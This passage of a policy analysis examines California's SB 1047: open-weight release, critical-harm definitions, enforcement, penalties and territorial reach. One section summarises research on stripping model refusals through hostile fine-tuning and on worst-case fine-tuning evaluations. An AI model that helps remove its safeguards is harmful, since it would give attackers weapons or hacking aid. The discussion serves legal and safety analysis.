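The answer depends on what the company learned before release. In one version of the case, its testers remove the refusals and ask biologists to get as much help as they can from the unprotected model, and the biologists find that it adds almost nothing to what a library offers. The company can then release the weights lawfully. The later attack does not prove that it broke the law, because reasonable care depends on what the company did and could have known. The attack might also fall outside the definition of a critical harm if the model had not materially helped.

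In another version, the biologists find that the unprotected model could guide a beginner through the hardest steps. The company publishes the weights anyway and relies on the refusals. The Attorney General would have a strong case, because a safeguard that anyone can remove for a few hundred dollars does little to reduce the risk. The company might have been able to sell access to the same model lawfully through its own servers, where it could block dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts.

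Testing only the model that refuses would have been a breach in itself.

The bill therefore did not ban open release, but it could have made it unlawful to openly release a model that was very dangerous without its safeguards. For such a model, the effect might have been close to a ban, because a company can't recall the weights or add protections to other people's copies. Opponents saw this as a penalty on openness, while supporters saw it as the purpose of the bill because they thought a company should not publish a model it can't make safe.

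### How well safeguards hold up

The argument depends on safeguards being cheap to remove, which they were in 2024, according to an estimate that Brookings cited. More recent research suggests that the problem persisted, but that developers now have better options.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) reported that existing safeguards added after a model's main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The researchers instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, so that the models never learned it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, but they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with a question. The researchers tested fairly small models, so the result may not carry over to models large enough for the bill to cover.

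A developer can also measure what malicious users could do with a model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that even this version performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both areas.

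This is close to the test that the worked case calls for, and it weakens the complaint that developers couldn't assess what others might do with their models. Although developers can't foresee every modification, they can try the worst ones themselves. A company that skipped such a test would also have compared badly with its peers once others were running it.

### What negligence law already required

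Wiener argued that developers of any size could already be sued if their models contributed to harm. Brookings concluded that the bill's effect on open release mattered only to the extent that existing law did not already impose a similar standard of care.

Under California negligence law, a person can be liable for harm that someone else directly causes. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. The victims of the attack in the worked case could similarly argue that publishing a model known to help with weapons, with safeguards known to be weak, created a foreseeable risk.

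The victims would not be certain to win. Courts are more reluctant to hold a defendant responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime than for a stranger's careless driving. The victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference, and in 2024 there was no settled case law on published model weights.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was much narrower than Wiener suggested. It pointed out that contracts govern most uses of software and that California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. Neither point applies to the worst cases, such as a death in an attack, because the victim has no contract with the developer and the harm is not purely financial.

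The argument is stronger for cyberattacks that only interrupt business. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court did not let businesses recover income they lost because of a gas leak that had not injured the plaintiffs or damaged their property. Victims of such a cyberattack could face the same obstacle.

The bill would have gone beyond negligence law in other ways. It would have required tests and records before any harm occurred, and let the state sue over harm that private victims could not afford to litigate. The final text would also have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill or shifted it to users in exchange for access. Open licences usually disclaim liability, but these disclaimers would not have protected a developer that broke the bill's rules.

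### Whether the bill favoured closed models

The bill's safety duties applied equally to open and closed models, but developers of closed models could have met them more easily because they can monitor how people use their models, correct mistakes after release and refuse to fine-tune the models on dangerous data. Developers of open models have to do nearly all their safety work before release.

In *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview about the bill, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that companies releasing open-source code could not realistically track every change to it or make sure that an "off switch" worked, and that compliance would remain a significant burden despite the amendments. His objection about the off switch was out of date once the Assembly had limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. The difficulty of tracking changes still mattered,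 although the bill required developers to assess the risks of modification before release, not to follow each copy afterwards.

Andreessen Horowitz made a different complaint, that the bill set up "a parallel set of rules" for open models. It pointed to an advisory committee on open-source AI, whose guidelines it thought could only add to developers' burdens. The June amendments gave that committee power to write evaluation guidelines for open models that could not cause critical harms, and to advise on incentives such as tax credits for open models not covered by the bill. The guidelines were not binding. A court might have considered them when deciding what was reasonable, as the firm warned, but they were not a separate set of rules for dangerous open models.

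The firm was mostly right that the bill contained few specific benefits for open source. Wiener had pointed to the advisory committee and to a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for a member of the open-source community, but neither would have made it easier to release a particular model.

Any estimate of how many companies would have stopped publishing their largest models is a prediction. A cautious company might have held back a model that its tests suggested was safe, because a jury might later disagree and a release can't be undone. It might also have published a smaller model that the bill did not cover and sold access to the larger one. But a company that had tested a version of its model without safeguards and published the results would have had better evidence that it had taken care than most defendants in a negligence case.

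## What counted as a critical harm

SB 1047's main safety duties all depended on the term "critical harm". The definition was much narrower than opponents claimed when they said it could cover a phishing email, everyday chatbot mistakes, or any set of losses that added up to $500 million. However, the April wording had a flaw, and one clause remained open-ended in the final text.

### The four categories

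The bill's 8 April text defined "critical harm" as any harm listed under "hazardous capability". A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". In June the Assembly's privacy committee dropped that term and put the list under "critical harm". The table compares the April text, the June amendments and the final text.

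| | April | June amendments | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties | Same | Same |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties also count | The model must also carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it |
| Crimes by a model | At least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, if a human would have violated the Penal Code | Mass casualties also count; only serious or violent felonies | Limited human oversight; death, serious injury or property loss; a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
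| Other harms | Threats to public safety and security of comparable severity | "Grave harms" of comparable severity | Same as June |
| Link to the model | Significantly harder without a covered model | Caused or enabled by the model | Caused or materially enabled by the model |
| Exclusions | None listed | Publicly accessible information | Three, described below |

The Legislature never defined "mass casualties" or "damage", so it was unclear whether 20 deaths would be enough or whether a company's lost sales would count. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, health or safety "in the state", so an attack on another state's water supply would usually have fallen outside the cyberattack category. The final text raised the $500 million threshold with inflation from 2026. The April text did not, so its threshold would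 have fallen in real terms every year.

The Senate Judiciary Committee called the required level of "potential carnage" substantial. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit supporter of the bill, told the committee that the $500 million threshold was "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. It also objected that a weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties. A radiological device that made a city centre unusable but killed few people would not have met that condition. The Legislature kept both thresholds.

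### Harms that add up to $500 million

The claim that any harms totalling $500 million would count was false under the April, June and final versions of the bill. The harms also had to meet other conditions. For example, if a covered model made honest arithmetic errors in tax returns that cost two million households $300 each, the losses would total $600 million, but they would not count because the errors would be neither an attack on infrastructure nor a crime.

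Supporters sometimes encouraged the misreading by leaving out the conditions. The shortest summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's guide defines a critical harm as $500 million in damages from related incidents, or mass casualties, although the guide later quotes the full definition. Lawyers writing for clients were more careful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) included the conditions about critical infrastructure, precise instructions and human oversight.

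Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher whom the Chamber of Progress listed among the bill's opponents, made a more careful argument in the spring. The FBI had counted about $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime in 2023, so if 5 percent of criminals used the best open model available, he reasoned, they would account for about $625 million of those losses. He concluded that the bill could in effect ban any open model better than its predecessors, even one that had not increased the damage.

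Two conditions in the April text worked against Pope's argument. One covered related attacks on critical infrastructure, which does not describe thousands of separate frauds against individuals. The other required that the harm be harder to cause without the model, which would not be true if the model added nothing to the damage. Pope's argument therefore depended on the category for other harms of comparable severity.

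### The "comparable severity" clause

Critics were right that this clause was open-ended. The Legislature did not specify whether to measure severity in deaths, dollars or something else. It also did not require the harm to be sudden or to come from a single event.

There are good reasons to read the clause narrowly. It covered only harms to "public safety and security", and courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. If $500 million of losses alone were enough, the conditions attached to cyberattacks and crimes by a model would have had no purpose. A wave of email scams costing $500 million would almost certainly have fallen outside the clause. It is less clear whether the clause would have covered a wave that cost $20 billion and made people afraid to use their banks.

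The Legislature had a reason to include a clause covering unnamed harms similar in gravity to those the bill listed. If a model helped someone build a conventional truck bomb that killed 300 people, the attack would involve no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, no cyberattack and no autonomous model. Few people would want a catastrophe bill to ignore it. But the complaint that the clause was vague was fair, and the clause made compliance harder, because a company can design a test for help with nerve agents more easily than a test for harms the bill didn't name.

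### Everyday uses

In the spring, the Chamber of Progress told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". That claim was false according to the bill's text. Cheating on homework, libel, biased hiring and lost jobs can all be serious problems, but they were not among the critical harms the bill listed and do not resemble them.

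Medical uses are harder to classify. If a hospital chain let a covered model set drug doses with almost no human review, arguably an everyday use, and the model's errors killed several hundred patients in a year, the deaths might have counted as a critical harm. The final text covered mass casualties from a model acting with limited oversight if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime requiring gross negligence. A doctor who made the same errors through gross negligence could face a manslaughter charge. The June wording covered only serious or violent felonies, which would have made that argument harder.

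### The link between the model and the harm

The strongest criticism of the April text concerned its test of whether a harm would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without any covered model. A gang in 2028 might use a covered model to translate messages, keep accounts and fix ordinary code, and then attack a power company using skills it already had. The model would have given no specialised help, but the gang might have needed twice as long without it. A court could have decided that the attack met the test, in which case the model's general usefulness would have counted as a hazardous capability.

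The problem would have grown over time. By 2028, most useful assistants might have met the April version's performance test for covered models, leaving only much weaker software for the comparison. The claim that the bill could penalise general usefulness was a fair reading of unclear text.

The drafters still needed roughly this kind of comparison. If the bill had compared each model with every other model on the market, two companies selling equally dangerous models could each have argued that criminals would have used the other's model instead.

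By 5 June the Legislature had partly solved the problem, as the privacy committee's marked-up copy of that version shows. The comparison was now with having no covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The gang in the example could still have used exempt models, so a developer could argue that its own model had helped no more than those models would have.

The committee then removed the comparison because it thought the test excluded too many harms. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The June amendments instead counted any listed harm "caused or enabled" by a covered model.

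The change dealt with the robot but made the problem of general usefulness worse. "Enabled" had no qualifier, and the only exclusion, for public information, would not have helped a developer whose model had done the gang's accounts. Critics had a better argument on this point from the June amendments until August than in early June.

The August amendments changed "enabled" to "materially enabled". Mowshowitz took this to mean a significant contribution that was "counterfactually important to the outcome", and he thought courts would probably have required that anyway. The bill didn't define "materially", but bookkeeping and translation probably wouldn't have qualified.

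### The exclusions

The privacy committee drafted a version of the exclusion for public information in June, although Mowshowitz listed it among the August changes. The June version excluded harms from information a model provided if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee called this solution imperfect. It worried that AI models would in effect inherit the protections websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for most of what their users post. It also noted that information found online might have come from another advanced AI model.

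The California Legislature's August text excluded information only if an ordinary person could reasonably find it in public without using a covered model or a derivative of one. This addressed part of the committee's concern. It also meant that a technique known only to a few specialists would not count as public just because an obscure journal had published it.

It was unclear whether the exclusion for public information covered something new that a model produced by combining public facts. If a model read forty papers on a pathogen and produced a working plan that none of them contained, its developer could argue that all the information was public, while the Attorney General could argue that the plan was not. The second argument seems stronger, because an ordinary person could not have found the plan anywhere. The exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have protected the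 developer of a model that carried out an attack itself, even if instructions for the attack were online.

August also brought two other exclusions:

- **Other software.** If someone combined a covered model with other software, the harm did not count unless the model had materially contributed to what that software could do. A developer would not have been drawn in because a criminal put an email-writing model and a separate piece of malware in the same package.
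- **The developer's role.** The harm had to be caused or materially enabled by the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. Mowshowitz described this as requiring a link to the developer's failure to take reasonable care, but the exclusion itself did not mention care. It probably added little, since a harm that depends on a model usually also depends on someone having created it.

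### A phishing email and an attack on the grid

Dean Ball used the example of a chatbot-written phishing email to a wastewater plant to make a point about perjury, and the Chamber of Progress reprinted it. The example is also a useful test of the definition of critical harm. Suppose, in the critics' favor, that the chatbot is a covered model and that the attack causes $600 million of damage.

In the second case, a group with modest technical skills asks a covered model for a way into a power company's control systems. The model finds a previously unknown flaw and gives step-by-step instructions for exploiting it. The group follows them and causes $900 million in damage to equipment.

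| Condition | Phishing email | Attack on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| **April:** at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Yes, by assumption | Yes |
| **April:** someone could use the model to enable the attack | Arguably | Yes |
| **April:** the attack would be significantly harder without any covered model | No | Yes |
| **Final:** mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Yes, by assumption | Yes |
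| **Final:** the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it | No | Yes |
| **Final:** the model caused or materially enabled the harm | Probably not | Yes |
| **Final:** no exclusion applies | Doubtful | Yes |

The phishing email would not qualify under the April text because the attacker didn't need a covered model, since a weaker chatbot or a friend with good English could have written the same message. The final text excludes it more clearly, because writing one email is neither conducting a cyberattack nor explaining how to conduct one. The result would change if the model itself had sent thousands of tailored emails, tried the stolen passwords and moved through the plant's network, because it would then have carried out the attack.

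Ball's comparison to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang fails as an objection to the definition of critical harm. A robber can use almost any car, and the bill already made allowance for help that was easy to replace. Under the April text, the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, and under the final text, the model had to contribute materially to it. An ordinary bank robbery would also cause far less than $500 million in damage.

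The attack on the grid meets every condition in both versions, but small changes to the facts would matter. If complete instructions had been on a public website for a year, the group could have carried out the attack without the model. The April comparison would have failed, and the final text's exclusion for public information would probably have applied. If a security bulletin had described the flaw without a published way to exploit it, the developer's case would have been much weaker, because an ordinary person could not have turned the bulletin into an attack.

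Under the April text, showing that a rival's covered model could have found the same flaw would not have helped the developer, because the text compared having a covered model with having none. Under the final text, the developer could have tried to argue that its model's help was not material because another model would have given the same help. The exclusion for public information would not have supported that argument, since it did not count covered models as public sources.

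Even a clear critical harm would not have proved that the developer broke the law, because the bill had a separate test for penalties.

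## Who could enforce the bill, when, and with what penalties

SB 1047 left enforcement to California's Attorney General, who would have had to sue a developer in civil court and win. Critics said the bill went further and would create a licensing regime, a state office with "police powers", or a new kind of liability for AI companies. The police-powers claim was false according to the bill's text. The licensing claim was also false for most of the year, but the version of the bill in print from 20 June to 3 July contained something close to a licence. The liability claim was partly right.

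Penalties did not depend on whether an incident met the bill's definition of critical harm. Under the final text, a developer could be penalized for a violation that injured one person, but not for a $900 million attack on a power grid if the developer had met all its duties.

### Who could sue, and what a court could order

The 5 June text allowed only the Attorney General to sue. On 3 July the Assembly added the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, for cases about retaliation against whistleblowers, but it removed the commissioner in August. People harmed by a model could not sue under the bill itself. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary order.

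The two most important remedies here are civil penalties, which are fines paid to the state, and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. From June onwards, the bill made one or the other depend on roughly the same list of events: someone's death or injury, damaged or stolen property, or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The table shortens this list to "harm or imminent threat".

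| | 5 June | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a developer | Any violation from 2026 | Any violation from 2026 | Only for harm or imminent threat, from 2026 |
| Injunction | Only for harm or imminent threat | Only for harm or imminent threat | Any violation |
| Order to delete a model | As for injunctions, and only for violations from 2026 | As for injunctions | Not mentioned |
| Order to shut a model down | Any violation from 2026; before that, only for an imminent threat | As for injunctions | Not mentioned |
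| Damages | Any violation from July 2025 | Any violation | Any violation |

The bill's 5 June text listed shutdown orders in a separate paragraph from injunctions and did not apply the harm condition to them. A court could therefore have shut down a model that had hurt nobody, although the privacy committee's summary for the 18 June hearing described the condition as covering shutdown orders too.

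In a hearing transcript published by the news organisation CalMatters, Wiener accepts the committee's amendments. He had also promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he would restructure the enforcement section. The rewrite appeared on 3 July and extended the harm condition to shutdown orders but not to penalties.

In August the Assembly moved the condition from injunctions to penalties. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought millions of dollars in penalties from a developer that never sent the state its safety protocol, but could not have obtained an injunction making the developer send it. The final text reversed this, allowing the injunction but not the penalty. Both versions also let a court grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, but judges are usually reluctant to use such a general clause to get around a specific limit.

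The August change also tightened the link between the violation and the harm. The July version would have let a court issue an injunction about a covered model that "has caused" harm. The final text required the violation itself to cause the harm or pose the threat. If a developer filed a statement late and a criminal separately used its model in a robbery, the late filing would not have led to a penalty, because it did not cause the robbery.

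The Assembly also deleted the words that let courts order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but this did not clearly remove the power. The final text allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" without specifying what an injunction could require, so the Attorney General could still have asked for a shutdown, and a court would have decided whether such a drastic order was justified.

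A bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, and the Attorney General could have sought injunctions and damages from then on. But developers would have faced penalties only for violations from 1 January 2026.

### The penalty for a $100 million training run

The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if training cost more than $100 million. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for the smallest such models. The Legislature set no minimum, so a court could have chosen a much smaller figure.

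Before 5 June, the percentages applied to all non-labor costs of developing the model. If the same company had also spent $40 million on data and other non-labor costs, its maximum penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million. The privacy committee's summary of the bill still gave the old formula at the hearing on 18 June.

The table compares the July and final texts for that $100 million run, assuming that the violations happen in 2026 or later.

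| Case | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never sends the state its protocol, and nobody is hurt | Up to $10 million; no injunction | No penalty under the bill's own scale; injunction possible |
| The developer skips tests that would have prevented a death | Up to $10 million; injunction possible | Up to $10 million; injunction possible |
| The same developer does this again | Up to $30 million; injunction possible | Up to $30 million; injunction possible |
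| The developer meets every duty, and an attack using its model causes $900 million of damage | Nothing | Nothing |

The Legislature did not explain how to count violations. If a court found ten separate violations in one lawsuit and treated nine of them as "subsequent", the maximum penalty would be $10 million plus nine times $30 million, or $280 million, nearly three times the cost of the training run. A court might well have treated related failures as one violation, but the text did not require it to. Operators of computing clusters faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, and the bill capped their total for related violations at $10 million. It set the same cap for auditors but none for developers.

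Under the July text, the lack of a limit on total penalties would have been a serious worry, because many paperwork failures could in theory have added up to a huge sum. The August condition removed most of that risk by counting a violation towards a penalty only if it caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

The penalty depended on the computing power "used to train the covered model", and the Legislature did not say whether, for a fine-tuned model, that included an original training run that someone else had paid for. In the earlier example, 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning costs $42 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $4.2 million if only the fine-tuning counted.

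After a catastrophe, the penalty would probably have been a small part of what the developer owed. A $10 million penalty would have been 2 percent of the $500 million threshold in the bill's definition of critical harm. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which had no ceiling, and punitive damages under a section of the Civil Code that requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

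### Enforcement before anyone was hurt

Developers objected most to penalties that did not depend on harm. In July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked lawmakers in a letter to narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, citing TechCrunch, wrote that the August amendments included several of Anthropic's recommendations, among them looser legal liability. It said the earlier version let the Attorney General sue for negligence before a catastrophe.

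A reasonable argument for Anthropic's position is that experts did not agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities. If a court had penalised a company before any accident had happened, on the grounds that its testing was inadequate, it would have been choosing between expert opinions with little evidence about which was right.

The case against it is that some disasters are too big for a later lawsuit to remedy. A company that can afford a $100 million training run may be unable to pay for several billion dollars of damage. If it would go bankrupt before paying in full, the threat of damages gives it less reason to be careful than the harm warrants. Penalties for skipping precautions avoid this problem because they are small enough to pay and can be imposed before a disaster.

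Even after the August compromise, the bill allowed more enforcement before harm occurred than a short summary might suggest. The Attorney General could still have sued over any violation to get an injunction. A penalty was also possible before anyone was hurt if the violation posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For example, a company might have met that condition by publishing the weights of a model that its own testers had found could guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

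The list of harms was also broad, and it included "theft or misappropriation of property". If a developer violated the bill by neglecting its cybersecurity and a criminal group stole the model's weights as a result, the theft would count under a literal reading, because the weights are the developer's property. The company could have owed a penalty of up to $10 million even if the thieves never used the model. A court might have doubted that the Legislature meant to punish a company for a theft it suffered, but the cybersecurity duty was partly meant to prevent the theft of weights.

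The Attorney General could probably have sought small penalties even for harmless violations that did not qualify for SB 1047's large ones. California's Unfair Competition Law already lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and breaking another statute can count as one. SB 1047's enforcement section did not limit the application of other laws.

### Whether the bill created a licence

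A licence is permission that someone must have before doing something. For example, a US drug company can't sell a new drug until a federal agency approves it. In its June analysis, the privacy committee flatly denied that the bill would create a "state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

The committee was right about the 5 June text. No official had to approve a model before release, though a court could have intervened later. The Frontier Model Division could not reject a certificate claiming the limited duty exemption. A developer without the exemption decided for itself whether the risk of release was unreasonable, and had up to 30 days after putting the model into use to submit its first certification after testing.

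However, the same committee document proposed an amendment that weakened its denial. From 2028, a developer would have had to obtain a certificate of compliance from a private outside auditor, accredited by the Division, before using or releasing a covered model. This requirement was close to a licence, because a developer that no state-accredited auditor would certify could not lawfully have released its model.

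This requirement was in the bill's published text for 13 days. The 3 July text replaced it with a yearly audit, which would produce a report but would not decide whether a developer could release anything. Calling the bill a licensing regime on 25 June was a fair reading of the text, provided the speaker said that the requirement would start in 2028, but by August the claim was out of date at best.

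The Division could charge a fee for submitting a certification, which may have added to the impression that developers needed a licence. The fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of administering the section, and paying one did not give a developer permission to do anything.

### The Frontier Model Division and "police powers"

The claim that the Division would have "police powers", which Brookings quoted from an unnamed critic, is false in the ordinary sense of the words. The Division could not arrest or prosecute anyone, search an office, seize computers, fine a developer, stop a training run or bring a lawsuit. It could advise the Attorney General about possible violations, and the Attorney General could ignore the advice.

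Lawyers also use "police power" to mean a state's general authority to pass laws that protect health and safety. California uses that power when it regulates restaurants, so the term in this sense does not distinguish SB 1047 from other health and safety laws.

The table lists the Division's main powers under the 3 July text and what happened to them in August.

| Power | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|
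| Receive developers' certifications and incident reports | Division | Attorney General |
| Review certifications each year and publish a summary | Division | Nobody |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Division | Nobody |
| Change the FLOP thresholds | Division, under the Board's supervision | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Set standards for audits | Division, through guidance | Agency, through binding rules that the Board approves |
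| Issue guidance on preventing critical harm | Division | Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Obtain records of customer checks from cluster operators | Division or Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Advise on when AI incidents might justify a state of emergency | Division | Nobody |
| Charge fees | Division | Nobody |
| Propose jury instructions | Division | Nobody; the bill listed factors for courts instead |

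The Division's closest thing to an investigative power was its right to obtain records from cluster operators, who had to keep them for seven years and hand them over on request. The records could have helped an official find a company that was training a covered model without telling the state. But they came from cloud providers, and the bill gave the Division no matching right to inspect a developer's own files.

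The emergency provisions would only have required the Division to issue guidance on which kinds of AI incident would probably amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The governor already had the power to declare emergencies, and the bill specified that the guidance would not limit or change that power.

Critics had a better argument about the Division's guidance. Under the 5 June text, a developer without the exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's guidance on safety risks. Its protocol also had to meet any other criteria the Division set. This would have given the Division something close to the power to make law. From 20 June, developers only had to "consider" applicable guidance, and a court could decide how much weight to give it. The claim that officials would write binding safety rules was therefore a fair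 reading of the text in early June, but it was out of date by July.

### What replaced the Division

In the final text, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state department, took over writing rules and guidance. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, it had to update the two FLOP thresholds, issue binding audit requirements, and publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The audit requirements and the guidance had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models.

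The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all of this before it took effect. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two more members.

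The Board could block a regulation, but it had no power over individual companies, so it could not review a protocol, approve a model or order an investigation. Its members could not have a financial interest in any entity the Board regulated. Employees of a company with a covered model would normally own shares or draw a salary there, so they probably could not have taken the industry seat. It would more likely have gone to someone from a smaller firm, or to a former employee who had sold their shares.

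Yearly audits were due to begin in 2026, but the agency had until 2027 to write the rules for them, so the first audits might have followed only the profession's "best practices". The Attorney General would have received developers' statements, incident reports and redacted protocols, and could have asked for unredacted copies of protocols and audit reports. But after August the bill no longer required any official to review the filings each year or to tell the public what they contained. Dropping that requirement was a real concession to companies worried about an intrusive regulator, but a loss for supporters, because violations that caused no visible harm would have been easier to miss.

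### Whether the liability was new

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to cause harm, "as opposed to automatically defaulting to the developer". Under the bill's text, a developer was liable only for breaking its own duties, so the suggestion of automatic liability was false, as was Li's similar claim.

More broadly, Wiener said that careless developers already faced lawsuits, while Andreessen Horowitz thought existing liability was much narrower. Wiener's argument is stronger for attacks that kill people, and the firm's is stronger for attacks that only cost businesses money. But the bill could have changed the outcome in both cases.

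If an attacker used a covered model to interrupt a city's water supply and 3,000 restaurants and shops lost $600 million in sales, most of them would have trouble suing for negligence. The final text let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages" without excluding financial losses. It did not specify whose losses counted or who would receive the money, whereas the June text had mentioned damages "to persons aggrieved". A court might have let the state recover the lost sales, or it might have assumed that the usual limits on recovering financial losses still applied.

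A company that pays the developer for access to the model could also lose money when the model fails, and its contract would often cap what it could recover. The final text voided waivers of liability for violating the bill, so a cap could not have protected the developer from a claim that depended on a violation. The cap would still have applied to ordinary disputes, such as one over a weekend outage.

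The bill would also have made related companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and the arrangement would stop the state from collecting. California courts can already disregard the legal separation between related companies in some cases, but SB 1047 would have required them to do so "to the maximum extent allowed by law" when both conditions were met.

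The bill's least noticed effect would have been on private lawsuits, although it created no new right to sue. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the violation caused an injury of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim was someone the statute was meant to protect. If the attack on the water supply had killed people, their families could have argued that skipping the bill's required tests met these conditions. If a court agreed, the developer would have had to show that it had done what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would do. Wiener was right that the families could already sue, but SB 1047 could have made their case considerably easier to win.

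## Whether the bill reached companies outside California, and whether companies would leave

Opponents of SB 1047 often predicted that it would drive AI companies out of California. That prediction rested partly on the legal claim that a company could escape the bill by moving. The bill's text largely settles the legal claim, but estimating how many companies or engineers would have left requires other evidence.

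Y Combinator's June letter warned of grave harm to California's ability "to retain its AI talent", Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported on 21 June. According to the passage that Wiener later quoted, the letter also said that non-Californian companies would be "free from this burden as written", and that this created "a massive incentive" to take the work elsewhere.

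### What the text said about location

Wiener replied on 1 July that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) also told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat who opposed the bill, that the safety duties depended on doing business in the state, not on being located there. Some journalists reported this as fact, including Lovely (2024) in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*.

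In a letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz said that the 3 July text of the bill lacked "any nexus" to California, because a developer did not have to do business there, deal with Californians or "interact with the state in any way" to be covered.

The firm described the bill's wording correctly. The June definition of a developer, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarised it, depended on who did a model's initial training and mentioned no place. The California Legislature named no place in the final definition either, or in its definition of "person". Only the bill's definition of critical infrastructure mentions "the state". Read literally, the bill would have covered a company in Paris that trained a large enough model and never dealt with anyone in California.

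Y Combinator's claim was false on the text, since the bill "as written" had no exception for companies elsewhere. Wiener's account was a fair reading of unclear text, but he presented a rule as part of the bill when a court would have had to supply it.

He also said that the bill worked the same way as California's data privacy laws. But the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, unlike SB 1047, states that it applies to companies that do business in the state and protects people who live there. The Legislature amended SB 1047 twice in the three weeks after Andreessen Horowitz pointed out the gap, but did not add the phrase about doing business in the state.

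The law firm Foley & Lardner told clients in July that the bill applied to companies training or providing covered models "in California". The bill's definitions don't include those two words either, but the firm's reading is probably closer to what a court would have decided than either side's version.

### Why state law usually stops at the border

California courts presume that the Legislature means its laws to govern events inside the state. The presumption holds unless the Legislature clearly expresses a different intention or a court can infer one from the law's language, purpose, subject or history. This rule for reading statutes makes general words such as "any person" narrower than they look.

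In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the rule based on where the work happened. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained Oracle's customers in several states, including California. The court held that California's overtime law applied to the full days and weeks they worked in the state. It rejected their claim, under another California statute, for overtime they worked in other states, even though Oracle had its headquarters in California.

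The presumption would have helped a company that had no contact with California, but it does not support Andreessen Horowitz's wider conclusion that developers could avoid the bill's burdens "by moving out of state". A company that moved to Austin but kept selling its model to people in Los Angeles would still be acting in California, and a court could apply the law to that conduct without giving the law any force in Texas.

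Senator Scott Wiener would have had some support if a court had decided the case on the bill's purpose. The bill aimed to protect the public from catastrophes, and a dangerous model trained in Texas could harm Californians as easily as one trained in San Francisco. The bill's history was less helpful to him. When he published the outline that preceded SB 1047, his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described a framework for the safe development of AI models "within its borders", meaning California's. A court would have given the press release little weight, and his own letters little more, because California judges are wary of treating one legislator's view of a bill as the whole Legislature's.

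### The interstate commerce argument

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

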